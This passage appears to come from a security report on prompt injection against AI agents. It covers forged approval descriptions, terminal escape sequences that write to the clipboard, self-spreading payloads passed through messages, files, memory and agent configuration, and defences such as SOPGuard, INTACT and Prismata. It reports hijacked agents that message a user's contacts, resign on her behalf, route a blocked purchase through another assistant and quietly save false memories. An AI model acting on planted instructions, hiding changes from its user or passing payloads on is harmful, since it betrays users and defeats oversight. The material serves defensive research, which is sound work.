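An approval dialog usually shows the proposed command and a description that the model writes. The agent's software can copy the command exactly, so a programmer who reads all of it may notice something wrong. The description is much weaker evidence because it comes from the model that the attacker has already misled. When Claude Code told the user that the maintainer had suggested a package, it had misread the comments, and its description repeated the mistake. The user can't use that description to check the agent's judgement, because both depend on the same forged comment.

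Checkmarx recommends that developers generate the description from the finished command. In this case, the dialog would then describe installing a package without mentioning the maintainer. The user would no longer be falsely reassured, but she still wouldn't know whether the package was safe.

In the code-review attack, even the command was correct. The user had asked Claude Code to review a proposed change and accept it if it was good, and the dialog asked her to approve accepting it. She could follow Anthropic's advice and read every character without finding anything wrong, because the false part was the agent's earlier review. To find the malicious code, she would have to read the change herself outside the agent. Choi and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of having an agent review it.

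### Terminal output

Coding agents such as Claude Code often run in a terminal. Besides displaying text, terminals carry out control sequences, which are strings of characters that, for example, change the text's colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. One of these, OSC 52, sets the contents of the clipboard. As *Standards for ANSI escape codes* (2025) explains, it lets people working on a remote computer copy text from there to the clipboard of the machine in front of them.

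A terminal processes an escape sequence the same way whether it comes from a program the user trusts or from a stranger's text that the program prints. If the terminal allows OSC 52, an attacker can therefore reach the clipboard without a web browser or a click.

Rehberger, who later made the AI ClickFix demonstration, showed in 2024 that a language model can output such a sequence. *Terminal DiLLMa*, published on Embrace The Red, built on Leon Derczynski's discovery that many models can produce control characters. Rehberger wrote a small program that sent a file or web page to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the answer in a terminal. Instructions planted in the file or page led the model to include control sequences in its answer. In one demonstration, the user expected a summary, but the sequences changed the terminal's colours and cleared the screen.

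Rehberger also used this method to write text to the clipboard. Most of the terminals he tested removed the final line break when he pasted the text, but some kept it, so a planted command could run there immediately. He built the program himself to test the attack, so the demonstration doesn't show that any commercial agent behaved this way.

The basic fix is to have the program convert control characters into visible symbols before printing them. The user then sees some odd characters in the answer, but the terminal doesn't act on them. Rehberger recommends doing this by default, but each developer has to remember to do it wherever the program prints text from elsewhere.

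### Which products filter control sequences?

There seems to be no published survey of which terminals and agents block OSC 52, but individual reports show that protection has been uneven. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (April 2025) reported that Claude Code 0.2.76 did not filter control sequences from the descriptions and output of outside tools, so an attacker could use them to hide text from the user that the model could still read. That version is old, so the finding doesn't show how Claude Code behaves today.

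A more serious case involved Warp, a terminal with built-in AI agents. *When Terminal Output Owns Your Clipboard* (Pelaseyed, 2026) reports that Warp let any terminal output set the clipboard through OSC 52 without asking the user. It also let output request the clipboard's contents. A malicious program on a remote machine could therefore read a copied password or replace a wallet address as soon as the user copied it, neither of which a web page can usually do.

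*CVE-2026-48725* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw in Warp versions going back to April 2021. The flaw scored 8.1 out of 10 for severity, whereas Red Hat had rated the 2008 Flash clipboard attack as low. The Warp score is based on high impact ratings for both reading and altering the clipboard. Warp fixed the flaw in a May 2026 version with a setting that blocks OSC 52 unless the user allows it.

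Smaller tools have had similar problems. Claude HUD, a plugin for Claude Code, created clickable links from folder names and web addresses without removing control characters. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47090* (2026), an attacker could use those characters to write to the clipboard or forge a prompt. The plugin's developers have fixed the flaw.

Attackers can also use control sequences to tamper with approval dialogs. In the personal agent OpenClaw, an attacker could put them in a tool's details to change what the user saw when the agent asked for permission. OSV's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, lists versions from 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 as affected. Even if the model had written an accurate request, the user would have seen something else.

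These attacks don't always work, because terminals don't all support the same escape sequences. An attacker who plants OSC 52 in a web page usually doesn't know which terminal, if any, will display it.

### How these channels compare with the clipboard

Seeing a false account alert in a chat answer doesn't by itself protect the user, because she has no particular reason to doubt it. A planted link on the clipboard looks out of place if she remembers what she copied, but she has no similar memory to check the alert against.

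Text that disappears quickly can still be dangerous. The next copy may overwrite a link planted on the clipboard before the user pastes it. An approval dialog may appear for only a few seconds, but the user can't continue until she answers it. A chat answer lasts much longer, and the user may return to its links days later.

The model also has more opportunity to notice these attacks than with a hidden-effect click. In ChatGPhish and Lies-in-the-Loop, it read the attacker's instructions, so a better-trained model might have ignored them. In agent data injection, it read the false data, but the data contained no instruction to ignore. In Rehberger's terminal attack, the model writes the escape sequence itself, but when an agent runs a program that prints one, the terminal executes it whether or not the model reads the output.

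| Where the attacker's text ends up | What the user can see | How long it lasts | Whether the agent could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipboard, after a hidden-effect click | Nothing until she pastes | Until the next copy | Usually not |
| Chat answer | The text and links, but not where a QR code leads | As long as she keeps the conversation | Yes, but probably not the contents of a QR code |
| Shared conversation | All of it, on a genuine ChatGPT page | Until someone removes it | Yes, because ChatGPT wrote it |
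| Approval dialog | The request, though long text can hide the command and the description may be false | Until she answers | Yes, except for changes that control sequences make on the screen |
| Clipboard, after an OSC 52 sequence | Usually nothing until she pastes | Until the next copy | Yes if the model wrote the sequence, otherwise not always |

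## Can a payload spread through what agents write to other people and agents?

A link planted on the clipboard usually harms only one user. But many agents can also send messages, edit shared documents and post in group chats. If an agent copies a payload into one of these, and a recipient's agent does the same, the payload can keep spreading without further work by the attacker. Researchers have made this happen between test agents, but there seems to be no public report of it happening elsewhere.

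### When does a payload spread?

Suppose each affected agent sends the payload to n recipients, and each recipient's agent has a probability p of passing it on. One affected agent then leads to n × p more on average. The payload spreads if n × p is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less.

In an invented example, each hijacked agent messages all 200 of its user's contacts. If 2% of those contacts have an agent open the link, and one in five of those agents obeys the page, p is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 and n × p is 200 × 0.004 = 0.8. Each round of hijacked agents is on average 0.8 times the size of the one before, so the attack hijacks an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents in total, including the first.

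If 3% of contacts have an agent open the link, n × p becomes 1.2. The attack would then hijack about six agents in the tenth round and about 240 in the thirtieth. The same attack spreads further because more people are using agents.

Even then, an outbreak that starts from one user would die out by chance about 69% of the time, because the first few users may have no contacts whose agents are vulnerable. If the attacker started with ten unconnected users, all ten outbreaks would die out only about 2% of the time. The formula also assumes that every message reaches someone new. Friends share many contacts, so real growth would slow as the same people kept receiving the message.

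A payload can do harm without spreading in this sense. Even if no recipient's agent passes it on, 200 people have still received a phishing link from someone they know.

### Messages to a victim's contacts

Zenity Labs' attack on ChatGPT Atlas comes close to this example. The user asked Atlas to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in a thread on X. A planted comment led the agent to the researchers' website, which presented sending WhatsApp messages as a step in signing up. Atlas opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp account, read the contact list and messaged every contact. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the message asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too, which would in effect send them to the page that had hijacked the agent.

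That is one complete step, and it reached far more people than Pliny's clipboard trap, which affected only the user of the same browser. But Zenity didn't show a contact's agent repeating the step. The contact would have to ask an agent with access to her WhatsApp account to handle the sign-up. Many people would tap the link on their phones instead. They might still fall for a phishing page, but they wouldn't message all their contacts. Gulf News describes the use of agentic browsers as modest so far, so n was large in this attack but p was probably very small. Zenity gives no success rate either.

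Zenity reported the attack to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. On 17 February, OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". Zenity Labs writes that there is no patch, because an agent's job is to read content and act on it. When Zenity presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI said that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and that the ChatGPT app's browsing features now had them too. Both accounts could be true, since better protections can lower p without removing the weakness. Neither company has published results from repeating the test against the newer protections.

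In a second attack, Zenity hijacked Atlas and had it fill a basket on Amazon and change the delivery address. Atlas's software always stopped it from pressing the final purchase button, so the researchers had it ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. They didn't have to hijack Rufus, because the request came from the customer's own account and looked like hers. An attacker's instruction can therefore gain the user's authority when one agent repeats it to another, much as it does when the user pastes it into a chat box.

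### Files that carry instructions

An agent can also spread a payload by copying it from one file to another. *Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025) describes the "CopyPasta License Attack", which the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated. The researchers hid an instruction in the README of a software project template, in a comment that doesn't appear on the formatted page. They presented it as a software licence that had to appear in every file. When they asked Cursor, an AI code editor, to create a project from the template, it copied the hidden comment into the new README and added a line of code that contacted HiddenLayer's website. That line was fairly harmless, but an attacker could have used the same method to add a backdoor to the finished program.

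Yeung attributes the result partly to the importance coding assistants give software licences. Three other assistants, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the text into new files, although some interfaces may show the user the comment. Yeung calls the spread "semi-autonomous" because somebody has to reuse an affected file and ask an assistant to work on it. He also thinks a programmer who reviews the changes has a good chance of noticing the attack, because it often changes many files at once.

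Office documents may be a better carrier because people rarely review them line by line. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word by the researcher Håkon Måløy. The attacker hides instructions in tiny white text on a white background. Copilot discards colour and font size before processing the document, so it reads the instructions like any other text. When someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file. A tampered market analysis could alter a financial report this way, and then any later report based on it.

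Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026, but two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days, with no fix in place, and withheld the payload text.

For files, n is the number of new documents or projects that people make from an affected one. It may be small and take months to build up, but a file remains dangerous as long as people keep reusing it.

### Payloads in an agent's own memory

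An agent can also write a payload into its own persistent state, the files and memory that many personal agents keep and reread in later sessions. This state might record the user's preferences, past tasks and rules for how the agent should behave. A payload stored there can affect the agent long after the original web page or email is gone.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* measured each stage of such an attack with its WhisperBench benchmark. The researchers trained a model to write emails that would plant a false memory in an agent, and mixed one of these emails into an inbox of ordinary ones. They then asked the agent a related question in a new session to test for a later effect.

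When OpenClaw, running on GPT-5.4, checked the inbox on a schedule with no user present, it saved the false memory in 96.4% of 56 test cases. The memory influenced its later behaviour in 87.5% of cases, and the user would have seen no sign of the change in any of those. Anthropic's software for building agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, saved the memory in 73.2% of cases and acted on it in 71.4%. Simpler emails that only told the agent to save something without telling the user never worked on either model, so the attack takes some skill.

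The later-effect figures are probably higher than they would be for false memories in general, because the researchers started with 200 cases and kept only the 108 in which inserting the false memory directly changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4.

The attack was much easier to notice when the user also asked in the request what the agent had checked and done. OpenClaw then kept the change hidden in only 7.1% of cases, but it still saved the false memory in 67.9% and acted on it later in 48.2%. The user learns from the answer that something is wrong, but she still has to find and delete the false memory.

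### Writing a payload and acting on it

*AutoRedClaw* compares these two stages across more agents. Its benchmark, RedClaw-Bench, has 330 cases. Of these, 150 test whether something the agent reads during a task can get it to save a malicious instruction or install a malicious skill, which is a package that gives an agent a new ability. Another 150 start with the instruction or skill already in place and test whether the agent does the harmful thing. The last 30 are ordinary prompt injections that don't involve persistent state.

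| Agent framework | Models tested | Saved the payload | Acted on a saved payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 4 | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Nanobot | 4 | 64.2% | 73.5% |
| NemoClaw | 3 | 56.2% | 50.9% |
| ZeroClaw | 4 | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| SeClaw | 4 | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex | 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 1 | 26.7% | 21.7% |

Four of the seven frameworks exceeded 50% at both stages. Frameworks differed widely even with the same model. With GPT-5.4, OpenClaw saved the payload in 64.7% of cases and SeClaw in 9.3%. SeClaw also completed only about half of its ordinary tasks, so it may be safer partly because it carries out fewer instructions of any kind.

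These rates are a poor guide to how often a random attack would work, because the researchers kept only the automatically generated cases in which the attack had already succeeded against a test agent, OpenClaw running on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of the first 1,500 cases generated, 20.1% of the attempts to plant a payload and 46.1% of the attempts to trigger one passed this filter. Nobody has measured how often attacks succeed from start to finish, because the two stages use different cases, though multiplying OpenClaw's success rates for the two stages would suggest about 45%.

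Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, obeyed ordinary prompt injections in 23.3% of cases, far less often than it saved malicious instructions or skills. This may be because adding a line to a notes file looks more innocent than doing something harmful immediately.

The benchmark also sorts attacks by strategy, and the best strategy for planting a payload is not always the best for triggering one. "Poisoned Memory Propagation", in which the agent reuses false information as if someone had verified it, succeeded against OpenClaw in 19.0% of attempts to plant a payload and 66.7% of attempts to trigger one. The paper's written analysis gives no separate success rate for "Clipboard and Dataflow Confusion", the strategy closest to the café attack.

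### From one agent to the next

A saved payload can also include instructions for the agent to pass it on. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on copies of OpenClaw that shared a simulated group chat. An earlier version of the paper called the attack ClawWorm. An affected agent persuades another agent in the chat to add steps to its own main configuration file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session and treats as authoritative. The new steps make the second agent run the attacker's command whenever it restarts and send the same steps to other agents it meets.

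The payload reached the second agent through a web page, a skill from OpenClaw's online marketplace or the chat message itself. Zhang and colleagues ran 450 trials on each of five models.

| Model | Saved the payload | Ran it after a restart | Passed it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
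| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Overall, 63% of trials succeeded at all three stages. Skills were the most effective route, at 82%. Retrying also helped. The attacking agent could try up to three times, and DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after the last.

Kimi-K2.5 passed the payload on more often than it ran the attacker's command. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers", which infect others even though their owners may see no damage.

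In longer tests, the payload spread through as many as five agents in a row, the longest chain tested. Chains averaged 4.8 steps when agents recommended a skill and 4.1 when they shared a link. The average was 3.0 when each agent had to write out the payload itself, because the wording changed along the way. A "Coordinator directive" might become a "Peer suggestion", which the next agent was less likely to obey. With a link, the text on the page stays the same.

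### How fast could it grow?

Zhang and colleagues use the same growth condition as in the example of the 200 contacts. They assume that each affected agent meets five others in each cycle of interaction, and multiply that number by the overall success rate. This gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.20 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.00 for Kimi-K2.5, both well above 1. These results depend on the assumed number of contacts, and the calculation treats all five agents as equally vulnerable.

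The estimate is also too low in one respect, because an agent can spread the payload without running the attacker's command. The rate at which agents pass the payload on is therefore the better value for p. For Kimi-K2.5, that rate is 0.55, which gives 5 × 0.55 = 2.75.

Persistent state matters even more, because it increases n, the number of others an affected agent reaches. Atlas sent its WhatsApp messages once, but an agent whose configuration file contains a payload can send that payload in every session until someone removes it. Zhang and colleagues assume in their main projection that owners clean 5% of affected agents in each cycle. An agent would then stay affected for 20 cycles on average and could reach 100 others if it kept meeting new ones. The payload could spread even if only slightly more than 1% of those 100 passed it on.

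The projection shows which quantities matter, but it isn't a forecast, because real conditions would be less favourable to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues note that a busy chat contains many other messages, that people may notice an odd request to change a configuration file, and that owners may have changed the default settings. Agents in the same chat also meet each other repeatedly, so the number of new recipients would soon fall. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, isolating the agent's tools from its configuration files stopped the attack completely.

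A payload would also have to work on different kinds of agent. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to Hermes, a separate framework, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the equivalent attack on OpenClaw. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report a payload that made three hops across different frameworks without such adaptation. They used language models to search for wording that would keep its effect after an agent summarised or paraphrased it, which addresses the drift that shortened Zhang and colleagues' chains.

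Zha and Wang also found that agents obeyed a saved payload more often when the software loaded it into the user's message than into background instructions. However, they describe the rates only as "high" and "lower". They also withhold the names of the three frameworks while the developers work on fixes, so other researchers can't yet check the result.

### Has this happened outside a laboratory?

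A September 2026 report from OpenAI is also based on simulations. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, the company's automated attack-testing system found payloads that agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation and plans to train future models not to reproduce such text. The finding still matters because it suggests that an automated search can produce self-copying payloads.

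*AutoRedClaw* describes attacks on persistent state as "widely observed in practice", but one of its two examples is the laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues. The other is a set of real attacks that the security company Snyk found on OpenClaw's marketplace, where malicious skills disguised password theft and malware as routine setup steps. The attacker uploaded each skill and waited for people to install it, so these cases show that a good route for spreading exists, but not that agents were recommending the skills to one another.

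The term "AI worm" can also refer to a program that breaks into computers. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* describes one from the University of Toronto that uses language models to find and exploit known security flaws. It took control of 73.8% of an isolated test network in seven days. The payloads in this section instead spread because agents follow text they read and use permissions they already have.

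Human review may be one reason why no prompt injection is known to have spread widely. Yeung points out that Morris II, an earlier laboratory worm for email assistants, had a very high theoretical success rate but fell short in practice because people usually check an assistant's emails before it sends them. Each check lowers p, and agents that send messages without asking skip it. A slow spread through documents might also go unnoticed for some time, because each new carrier would look like an ordinary report.

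## What can stop an agent from writing the payload?

A good defence would have kept Pliny's link off the user's clipboard while still letting the agent copy something she asked for, such as a parcel's tracking number. Researchers have mostly worked on protecting the agent from hostile text, but the simplest remedies for this attack seem to be in the browser.

### Clipboard rules in the browser

The browser could stop treating an agent's click as user activation. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that browsers' checks on sensitive operations assume that a person performs each action. If the agent's click unlocked the clipboard in the Atlas demonstration, this change would have stopped the site from writing the link to it. The change wouldn't help against a site that already had permission to write to the clipboard.

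If an agent's clicks didn't count as user activation, more than copying would be affected, because user activation also unlocks other functions, such as opening pop-up windows. A site that opens its payment page in a new window might stop working for the agent. Chromium's tests require the agent's clicks to count, presumably for reasons like this. A narrower change would let the agent's clicks unlock everything except the clipboard.

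A browser could instead block all clipboard writes from a page while an agent is operating it. That would have stopped Pliny's link even if his site had permission to write to the clipboard. The user could still get her tracking number, because the agent can read it on the page and include it in its answer. She would lose text that a site provides only through a copy button, such as a sharing link created on request. The block would also have to last until the tab closes, because otherwise a page with permission could wait for the agent to finish and then write to the clipboard.

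Giving the agent its own clipboard is less restrictive. Copy buttons keep working and the agent can move text between pages, but nothing it copies reaches the user's clipboard. The separate clipboard that OpenAI gave Atlas's agent would have stopped Pliny's link if it also covers text that a page's script writes. The agent could deliver a tracking number by putting it in the chat or asking the browser to move it to the user's clipboard. The browser should probably display the text when it does this, since a planted instruction might cause the agent to hand over a link the user never asked for.

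A separate clipboard protects the user but not the agent. In Rehberger's AI ClickFix demonstration, Claude itself copied the command and pasted it into a terminal, so the attack would have worked even if Claude had a separate clipboard. Separation is also harder for an agent that operates the whole computer, because it uses the same programs as the user, which share the system clipboard.

The browser could also save the user's clipboard before the task and restore it afterwards. In the sandwich story, the sign-in address would be back in place long before she pasted it. But she might paste while the agent is still working, or copy something new that the browser then replaces with the old text. The browser could reduce the second risk by restoring only when the agent's page made the most recent change. Restoring the old contents could also bring back a copied password, which many password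 managers clear from the clipboard after a short time.

The mildest measure is a message telling the user that the café's site has copied a link to her clipboard. It doesn't block any copying, so the link still gets through, and a user who has turned to other work may never read the message. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* recommends a similar measure, showing in the chat the material that goes to the model, but warns that people may accept long documents blindly. A one-line message is easier to check. The browser could also keep a list of such changes, so that a user who ignored the message could later trace a strange link to the café's site.

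### Which products have these protections?

Atlas is the clearest example of a product with any of these defenses. It is unclear how Perplexity's Comet, Claude's Chrome extension or Chrome's own agent handle the clipboard, and their behavior can't be reliably inferred from that of another product. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compared seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026 and found wide differences in how much of a web page each agent could read and control. Claude's extension could even add its own scripts to pages. The study covered access to web pages, so it doesn't establish how the products treat the clipboard.

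A protection added to Chromium might also take time to reach agentic browsers. According to Trail of Bits, many of them run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches.

Vendors may not regard a click with a hidden effect as a flaw in their agent. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because they did not have a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. A page like Pliny's may contain no prompt injection, so vendors could decline a report about it for the same reason. Still, OpenAI gave Atlas a separate clipboard within a week of Pliny's video.

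### Running the agent somewhere else

Trail of Bits recommends running an agent's browsing tools in a separate browser instance that can't use the user's cookies, history or stored data. This would prevent many attacks on the user's accounts, but it might not prevent Pliny's attack. Two browsers on one computer normally share the system clipboard, so the link would still reach the user's clipboard unless that were isolated too.

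If the agent's browser runs on another machine, text it copies doesn't reach the user's clipboard unless the product synchronises the two clipboards. Guardio observed the same separation with downloads when a file fetched by ChatGPT's agent landed in the agent's virtual environment, not on the user's computer.

Isolating the agent interferes little with copying, because the agent can still report the tracking number in its answer. The bigger drawback is that a separate browser starts without the user's logins. The user can sign in again there, but Trail of Bits concedes that this adds friction and that isolation removes much of what makes agentic browsers convenient.

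A vendor could also limit the agent to reading. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the most restrictive browsers gave their agents only limited information about a page, in a predefined format. Limiting an agent to summarising pages would stop it from pressing the café's button, but also from ordering the sandwich.

### Letting the agent check the clipboard

Jones and colleagues found that an agent may press a button without checking what it does. Checking the clipboard afterwards would at least reveal one possible effect. The agent's software could watch the clipboard's change count and, if it changed after a click, show the model the new text and prompt it to judge whether the user's task called for it. A sandwich order clearly wouldn't call for it, so the software could then restore the old contents.

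This would probably have stopped Pliny's link, and a capable model should recognise a tracking number that the user asked for. But if the user copied a password while the agent was working, the check would send it to the company that runs the model. The check would also show the model a payload that the agent would otherwise never have read, and that payload could include an instruction to approve the change.

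The software can avoid both problems by telling the model only that the clipboard changed, and perhaps that the new text is a link. It could also undo every change that follows an agent's click, without involving the model, unless the user had asked for something to be copied. A check made immediately after the click would miss a script that waits a few seconds before writing, so the software should check again at the end of the task.

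Such a check needs testing against varied attacks, and *AutoRedClaw* offers a starting point. Its guidance for generating clipboard attacks includes varying the "retained transfer state", which would cover a link left on the clipboard after the task. The guidance also restricts attacks to mechanisms the test environment supports, so tests in a simulated browser without a working clipboard would never include the café attack.

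### How OpenAI trained Atlas to resist attacks

OpenAI's best-documented defence for Atlas acts on the model itself. In December 2025, OpenAI described a system for automated red teaming, in which software searches for successful attacks before criminals find them. The software is another language model that OpenAI trained as an attacker using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal.

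The attacker writes a candidate injection, such as a malicious email, and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on a task where it would come across the text. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection. It repeats this several times before committing to a final version. Training over many such attempts makes the attacker better at finding attacks that work. OpenAI believes that seeing the agent's full reasoning gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who lack that access.

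In one attack found this way, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it, teaching them to ignore the malicious instructions and continue with the user's task. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and the model's safety instructions. OpenAI had released one newly trained version to all Atlas users by the time it published its account. The company gives no attack success rates from before and after the training, so it is hard to judge how much the training helped.

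This method could help when a page tells the agent to copy a malicious "order link", because the agent reads the instruction. It can't do much about Pliny's button. Suppose an honest page and a tampered page give the agent the same observation, o. The model then clicks with the same probability, P(click | o), on both pages, however well OpenAI has trained it. Training could make the agent avoid both buttons, but it couldn't make the agent avoid only the bad one. To tell them apart, the agent needs more information, such as a report that the clipboard has changed.

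The search for attacks has a similar limitation, because the attacker model learns from attacks that count as successes. If the simulator doesn't record the clipboard, an attack that plants a link there looks like an ordinary click and earns no reward, so training doesn't steer the model toward that kind of attack. OpenAI doesn't mention the clipboard in its account, though it could presumably add it to the simulator.

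OpenAI's advice to users wouldn't have prevented the attack either. It recommends narrow, explicit instructions, but "order a sandwich from this café" is already narrow. It also recommends reviewing confirmation requests before a purchase, but the request would correctly describe the sandwich order.

Filters that look for planted instructions have the same blind spot, and they are unreliable even at their intended task. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on imitations of sites such as Reddit and GitHub. None combined a low miss rate with few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the pages with planted instructions but flagged 6% to 44% of clean pages, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the planted instructions.

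### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Several recent designs are based on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and are intended to limit the consequences. Google published one for Chrome's agent in December 2025, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's two main parts. A second model, which web content can't reach, vets each of the agent's actions. Chrome also restricts the agent to data from sites relevant to the task, so the agent can't see embedded frames that come from unrelated sites.

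Neither part would have stopped Pliny's link. Clicking "Add to basket" on the café's site is a relevant action on a relevant site, and the second model would be right to approve it.

#### Tracking where data came from

Wang and colleagues build on the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops scripts on one website from reading another site's data. An agent can get around this rule by reading private information on one site and typing it into another. When the second site contained planted instructions, Atlas did this in 99 of 150 runs. Their defence, SOPGuard, records the origin of everything the agent reads. When the agent summarises or combines material, a model identifies which sources the agent used and labels the new text with their origins. If the agent then tries to type the text into a different site, SOPGuard stops and asks the user.

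SOPGuard checks what the agent types into web pages. In Pliny's attack, the agent neither read nor typed the link, so SOPGuard would have had nothing to check. Wang and colleagues also treat a person's own copying and pasting as authorised, which makes sense when the same person does both, but in the clipboard attack the user authorised only the paste.

Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule. An agent that has read material from one site may send requests only to that site, and an agent that has read material from several sites may not send any. This rule would still permit the click on "Add to basket", because the café's site is the only one involved.

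#### Hiding untrusted text

Untrusted Content Masking, the defence by Nikolić and colleagues, stops the agent from reading text that the site's owner can't vouch for. On the café's site, a customer review would appear to the agent as a box labelled "review". If the agent needs to know whether a reviewer complained about late deliveries, it asks a separate model. That model reads the review but can return only a limited kind of answer, such as yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. An instruction hidden in the review therefore can't reach the agent.

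This defence would stop a planted review from telling the agent to copy a link. It would also slow some legitimate copying, since a discount code in a review might not fit any of the permitted answers. In an extended version, the agent can request the text itself, but the user has to approve the request first. With this option, agents completed as many tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab as they did without the defence.

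The guarantee depends on correct labels. Site owners can supply them, or a language model can infer them from the page's structure. In tests, the model missed none of the untrusted parts on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com, and 8.5% on GitLab. Iqbal notes that a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

The guarantee also requires an honest site owner. Nikolić and colleagues argue that a malicious site is unsafe regardless, because it can do harm as soon as it loads. They suggest using the defence with a list of trusted sites. Restricting the agent to that list would have blocked Pliny's site, but also the sites of most small cafés. A listed café's site could still become dangerous if someone tampered with it.

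#### Disabling buttons the task doesn't need

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also controls what an agent can click. A web page is a tree of nested elements. To decide whether the task needs a given button, Prismata gives a model only the user's request and the chain of elements from the top of the tree down to that button. A malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision because it isn't in the model's input.

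Sometimes the chain itself contains untrusted text, so Prismata also reads it from the top down and looks for signs, such as the heading "Reviews", that other people's content is about to begin. Prismata restricts permissions for everything below that point before the model reads it. Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real pages and found that only 0.10% were above something clickable and had no such sign.

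Whether Prismata would help against Pliny's trap depends on which account of the demonstration is right. If the agent pressed an ordinary button, Prismata would have allowed the click because the task needed it. If the page prompted the agent to press a separate copy button, Prismata might have disabled that button, since ordering a sandwich doesn't involve copying. But Pliny owned the page and could have labelled the button however he liked. Villa and colleagues designed Prismata for harmless sites that contain some hostile material, not for sites the attacker controls.

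#### Planning one element at a time

Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one page element at a time and hides the text of the others. The model decides whether the task needs that element and what to do with it. A planted note can therefore influence only the decision about the note itself, and the software rejects clicks on plain text. INTACT also records which company's script created or changed each element, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. Browsers don't keep this record. On 1,270 real pages, their usual method wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

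INTACT comes closest to catching a hidden-effect click. Suppose an advertising company's script attaches clipboard-writing code to the "Add to basket" button on an honest café's website. INTACT records that a third party has changed the button's behaviour, so it should ask the user before clicking. But the request wouldn't mention the clipboard, so the user would probably approve it. In Pliny's case, the site's own script wrote to the clipboard, so INTACT wouldn't have asked.

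A script running in the main page may need user activation before it can write to the clipboard, and the agent's click provides it. Iqbal excludes attackers who can run such scripts, on the grounds that they don't need the agent to reach their goal, but that isn't quite true for the clipboard.

#### What the tests found

| Design | Effect on attacks | Cost | Who may be hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
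| SOPGuard, by Wang and colleagues | Unauthorised transfers between sites fell to zero | 2.07% to 5.79% more time | The owner of the receiving site, or its users |
| Untrusted Content Masking, by Nikolić and colleagues | No attack succeeded | 1.05 to 1.84 times the price per task | Other people whose content appears on an honest site |
| Prismata, by Villa and colleagues | Average success fell from 85.5% to 0.7% | Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6% | Other people whose content appears on an honest site |
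| INTACT, by Iqbal | 12.8% got through, each at most as a request for consent, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner | Lost functionality on 3.7% of tasks; median planning time of 83 seconds instead of 2.5 | Third parties on an honest site |

The rows cover different attacks, so they don't show which design is best. INTACT's test was especially severe because Iqbal told the model to obey planted instructions, to simulate an agent that an attacker had already fooled. INTACT's planning time could fall to an estimated 12.5 seconds if the software made more of its decisions in parallel. SOPGuard's zero rate comes from the main benchmark, and attacks tailored to SOPGuard raised it slightly.

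### Adding the clipboard to these designs

These designs control what an agent reads, clicks and types on websites. The clipboard lies outside any one website, so a link can write to it without breaking any of their rules. INTACT, for example, sorts what an element can do into 13 effects, such as sending a request or opening another page. None of the 13 is writing to the clipboard. The closest is "execute", which covers running a script but leaves the script's consequences undetermined.

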